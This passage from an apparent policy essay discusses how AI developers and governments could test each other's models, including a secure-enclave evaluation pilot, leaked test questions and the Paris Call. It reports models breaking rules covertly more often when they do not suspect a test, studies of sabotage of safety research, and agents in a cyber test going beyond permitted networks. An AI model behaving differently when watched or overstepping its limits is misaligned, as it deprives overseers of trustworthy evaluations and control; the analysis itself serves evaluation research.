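Distillation seems easier to deal with. The 13 scheming scenarios took 1,300 runs for each model, and the harmful requests took about 1,200 more. That is probably too little to copy much of a frontier model, and the agreement could cap the number of queries. The models were also on sale already, so a company willing to break the rules could have queried them without an agreement.

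Liability is harder to limit. If a competitor warns in writing that a model is dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing is unlikely to last unless a law requires it of everyone, since a company that volunteers takes on a legal risk that competitors can avoid by refusing outside tests. This is plausible, but neither company has confirmed that legal risk was the reason.

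A company can also test competitors' models without arranging an exchange. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to provoke harmful behaviour in agents, using its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Testing through ordinary customer access avoids long negotiations, but the model's developer does not have to relax its filters or provide the model before release, when problems would be easiest to fix.

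### When the questions are secret too

Questions sent over an API arrive on the developer's computers. That may be acceptable for a test of general honesty, but a government might not want a foreign company to see its questions about biological weapons. The government could run the test on its own machines instead, but then the developer would have to give it the model's weights.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried a way around this with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. They put the model and the questions into an enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, believe that it was the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for evaluating AI across two organisations. It worked like this:

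1. Each organisation set up a server on its own computers. Anthropic's held the model and the UK institute's held the questions. Each also prepared a mock version with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write and try out a test program. The researcher submitted it with rules about which inputs it could use, when it could run and who would receive the output.
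3. Both organisations read the program and the rules. They could also check signed statements from the enclave's chips about the software running there.
4. Once both had approved and signed the code, their servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran on a rented Microsoft machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.
5. The program put the questions to the model inside the enclave and sent the results only to the researcher who had started the test.
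6. The enclave shut down and erased what remained.

The procedure was meant to let each side see the following.

| | UK institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | Yes | No |
| Real weights | No | Yes |
| Design of the model's network | Yes | Yes |
| Test program, rules and log of actions | Yes | Yes |
| Results | Only if its researcher started the test | Only if its researcher started the test |

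Neither side risked a real secret in the pilot. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for an Anthropic model, and five entries from CAMEL-bio, a collection of biology problems, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 600 times larger. The pilot therefore tested the procedure more than its security or speed.

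The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 26 minutes and 52 seconds preparing and approving the test. If every test needed that much preparation and approval, 100 different tests would add up to almost 45 hours of calls. Approval would probably take longer if real secrets were involved, because lawyers and security officials would also want to read the program.

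Both sides would have good reason to read the program carefully. An enclave hides its contents from outsiders, but a program running inside can still send them out as "results". If the output includes the model's full answers, the developer may be able to guess the questions from them, and the tester can use them for distillation. A program that returns only a total score, like a nuclear information barrier, reveals much less, but then the two sides could not check the marking by reading the answers, as OpenAI did.

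Trask and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hide the network's design, which a developer would normally want to protect. They also warn that a large model spread over many chips could leak information through the timing of messages between the chips. Their claim that nobody needs to trust the cloud company looks weaker now that researchers have extracted signing keys from AMD and Intel processors with cheap equipment. For a real test, the partners would need a site where neither could tamper with the machine.

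### Swapped models and leaked questions

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell a different one. Comparing attested hashes of the two models could expose the swap. But developers change their models often, so the partners would have to decide which changes require a new test.

Test results also depend on the software around a model. In the 2025 exchange, both companies relaxed their filters, so they learned more about the models themselves than about the products that customers used. Relaxing the filters is sensible if the worry is that somebody will steal the weights and run them without filters, but it is less useful for estimating how often ordinary users will get harmful answers.

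Leaked questions cause a different problem. If a developer trains its model on a fraction *f* of the questions until the model gets them all right, and the model would otherwise get a fraction *p* right, then:

expected score = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *p*

A model that deserves 60% would score 70% if a quarter of the questions had leaked:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70

On a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer would instead want a low score, and might train the model to refuse the leaked questions even though it could still answer similar ones.

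Testers can keep some questions in reserve and compare the model's scores on old and new ones. A large gap suggests a leak. But over an API, a reserve question is secret only until it is first used. The draft agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic relied on a promise not to keep data, which the other company would have found difficult to check. An enclave would let testers reuse secret questions, as long as the results didn't reveal them.

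### A model that notices the test

A model can still recognise a test when the testers use enclaves or secret questions. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. When they removed remarks showing that the model suspected a test, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore break rules more often when it thinks nobody is testing it.

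In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether GPT-5 and three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell tests from real use. They also placed the models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models, but not GPT-5's. Without the reasoning, a tester can't easily know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Even with the reasoning, the tester may not be able to tell, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

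The best way to make a test convincing may be to copy real work, with real documents and conversations. The developer has many of these, but they contain customers' secrets, and it will not want to share them with a rival. An outside tester may therefore have to rely on the developer for realistic material, which gives the developer another chance to influence the result.

### Who decides what to publish

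Test results can be dangerous. If a report shows that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, criminals learn which model to use and spies learn which weights to steal. Testers could give the full report to a few officials and publish only whether the model stayed below an agreed limit, but the public would then have to trust those officials.

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Some secrets deserve protection, but a developer with a veto could also block findings that were merely embarrassing. The 2025 exchange had a natural safeguard against this because each company was about to publish results on the other. An independent evaluator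 has no such leverage and may depend on the developer for future access.

It would help if, before testing starts, both sides agreed on a short list of facts that nobody may publish, such as details of a model's design, and agreed to let a third party settle disputes about the rest. At that point neither side would know whether the results were good or bad.

### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

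The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and its wording "where appropriate" leaves much for each company to decide. It also can't start mutual testing between the United States and China, because neither has joined.

The promise of shared alerts may be more useful, because a test can itself cause an incident. On 25 July 2026, UK AISI began a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into simulated networks. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. Models from two companies still went beyond the test's boundaries in some cases. Of 19 such events, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved the other company's models. UK AISI told OpenAI about this on 3 August. If a rival state had been running the test, the developer might have wondered whether the incident was an accident, so an agreement should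 say who supervises a test and how quickly they must report a problem.

### Less trust than joint training

Joint testing requires much less trust than joint training. A tester that only sends questions can't plant a backdoor, because its questions don't change the weights. It also can't copy the weights directly, whereas a dishonest partner in a joint training run could take the whole model. If a testing arrangement collapses, each developer still has its own model, and the worst losses are likely to be some test questions, some answers useful for distillation, and knowledge of the model's weaknesses.

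This advantage mostly disappears if the tester needs the weights and training data to look for a hidden objective, because sharing them exposes the developer to nearly the same risk of theft as a joint project would. Enclaves might eventually make such inspections safer. For now, rivals can most easily agree to tests that don't require this access, but those tests are the least likely to find a carefully hidden loyalty.

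Rivals could still start with the easy tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models once with little more than customer access, and states could begin with public models and questions they don't mind revealing. Each side would learn whether the other reports results honestly before risking anything valuable. But a tester that finds something alarming can warn the developer or the public and has no say over the model, while a partner in a joint project might have a vote on whether to release it.
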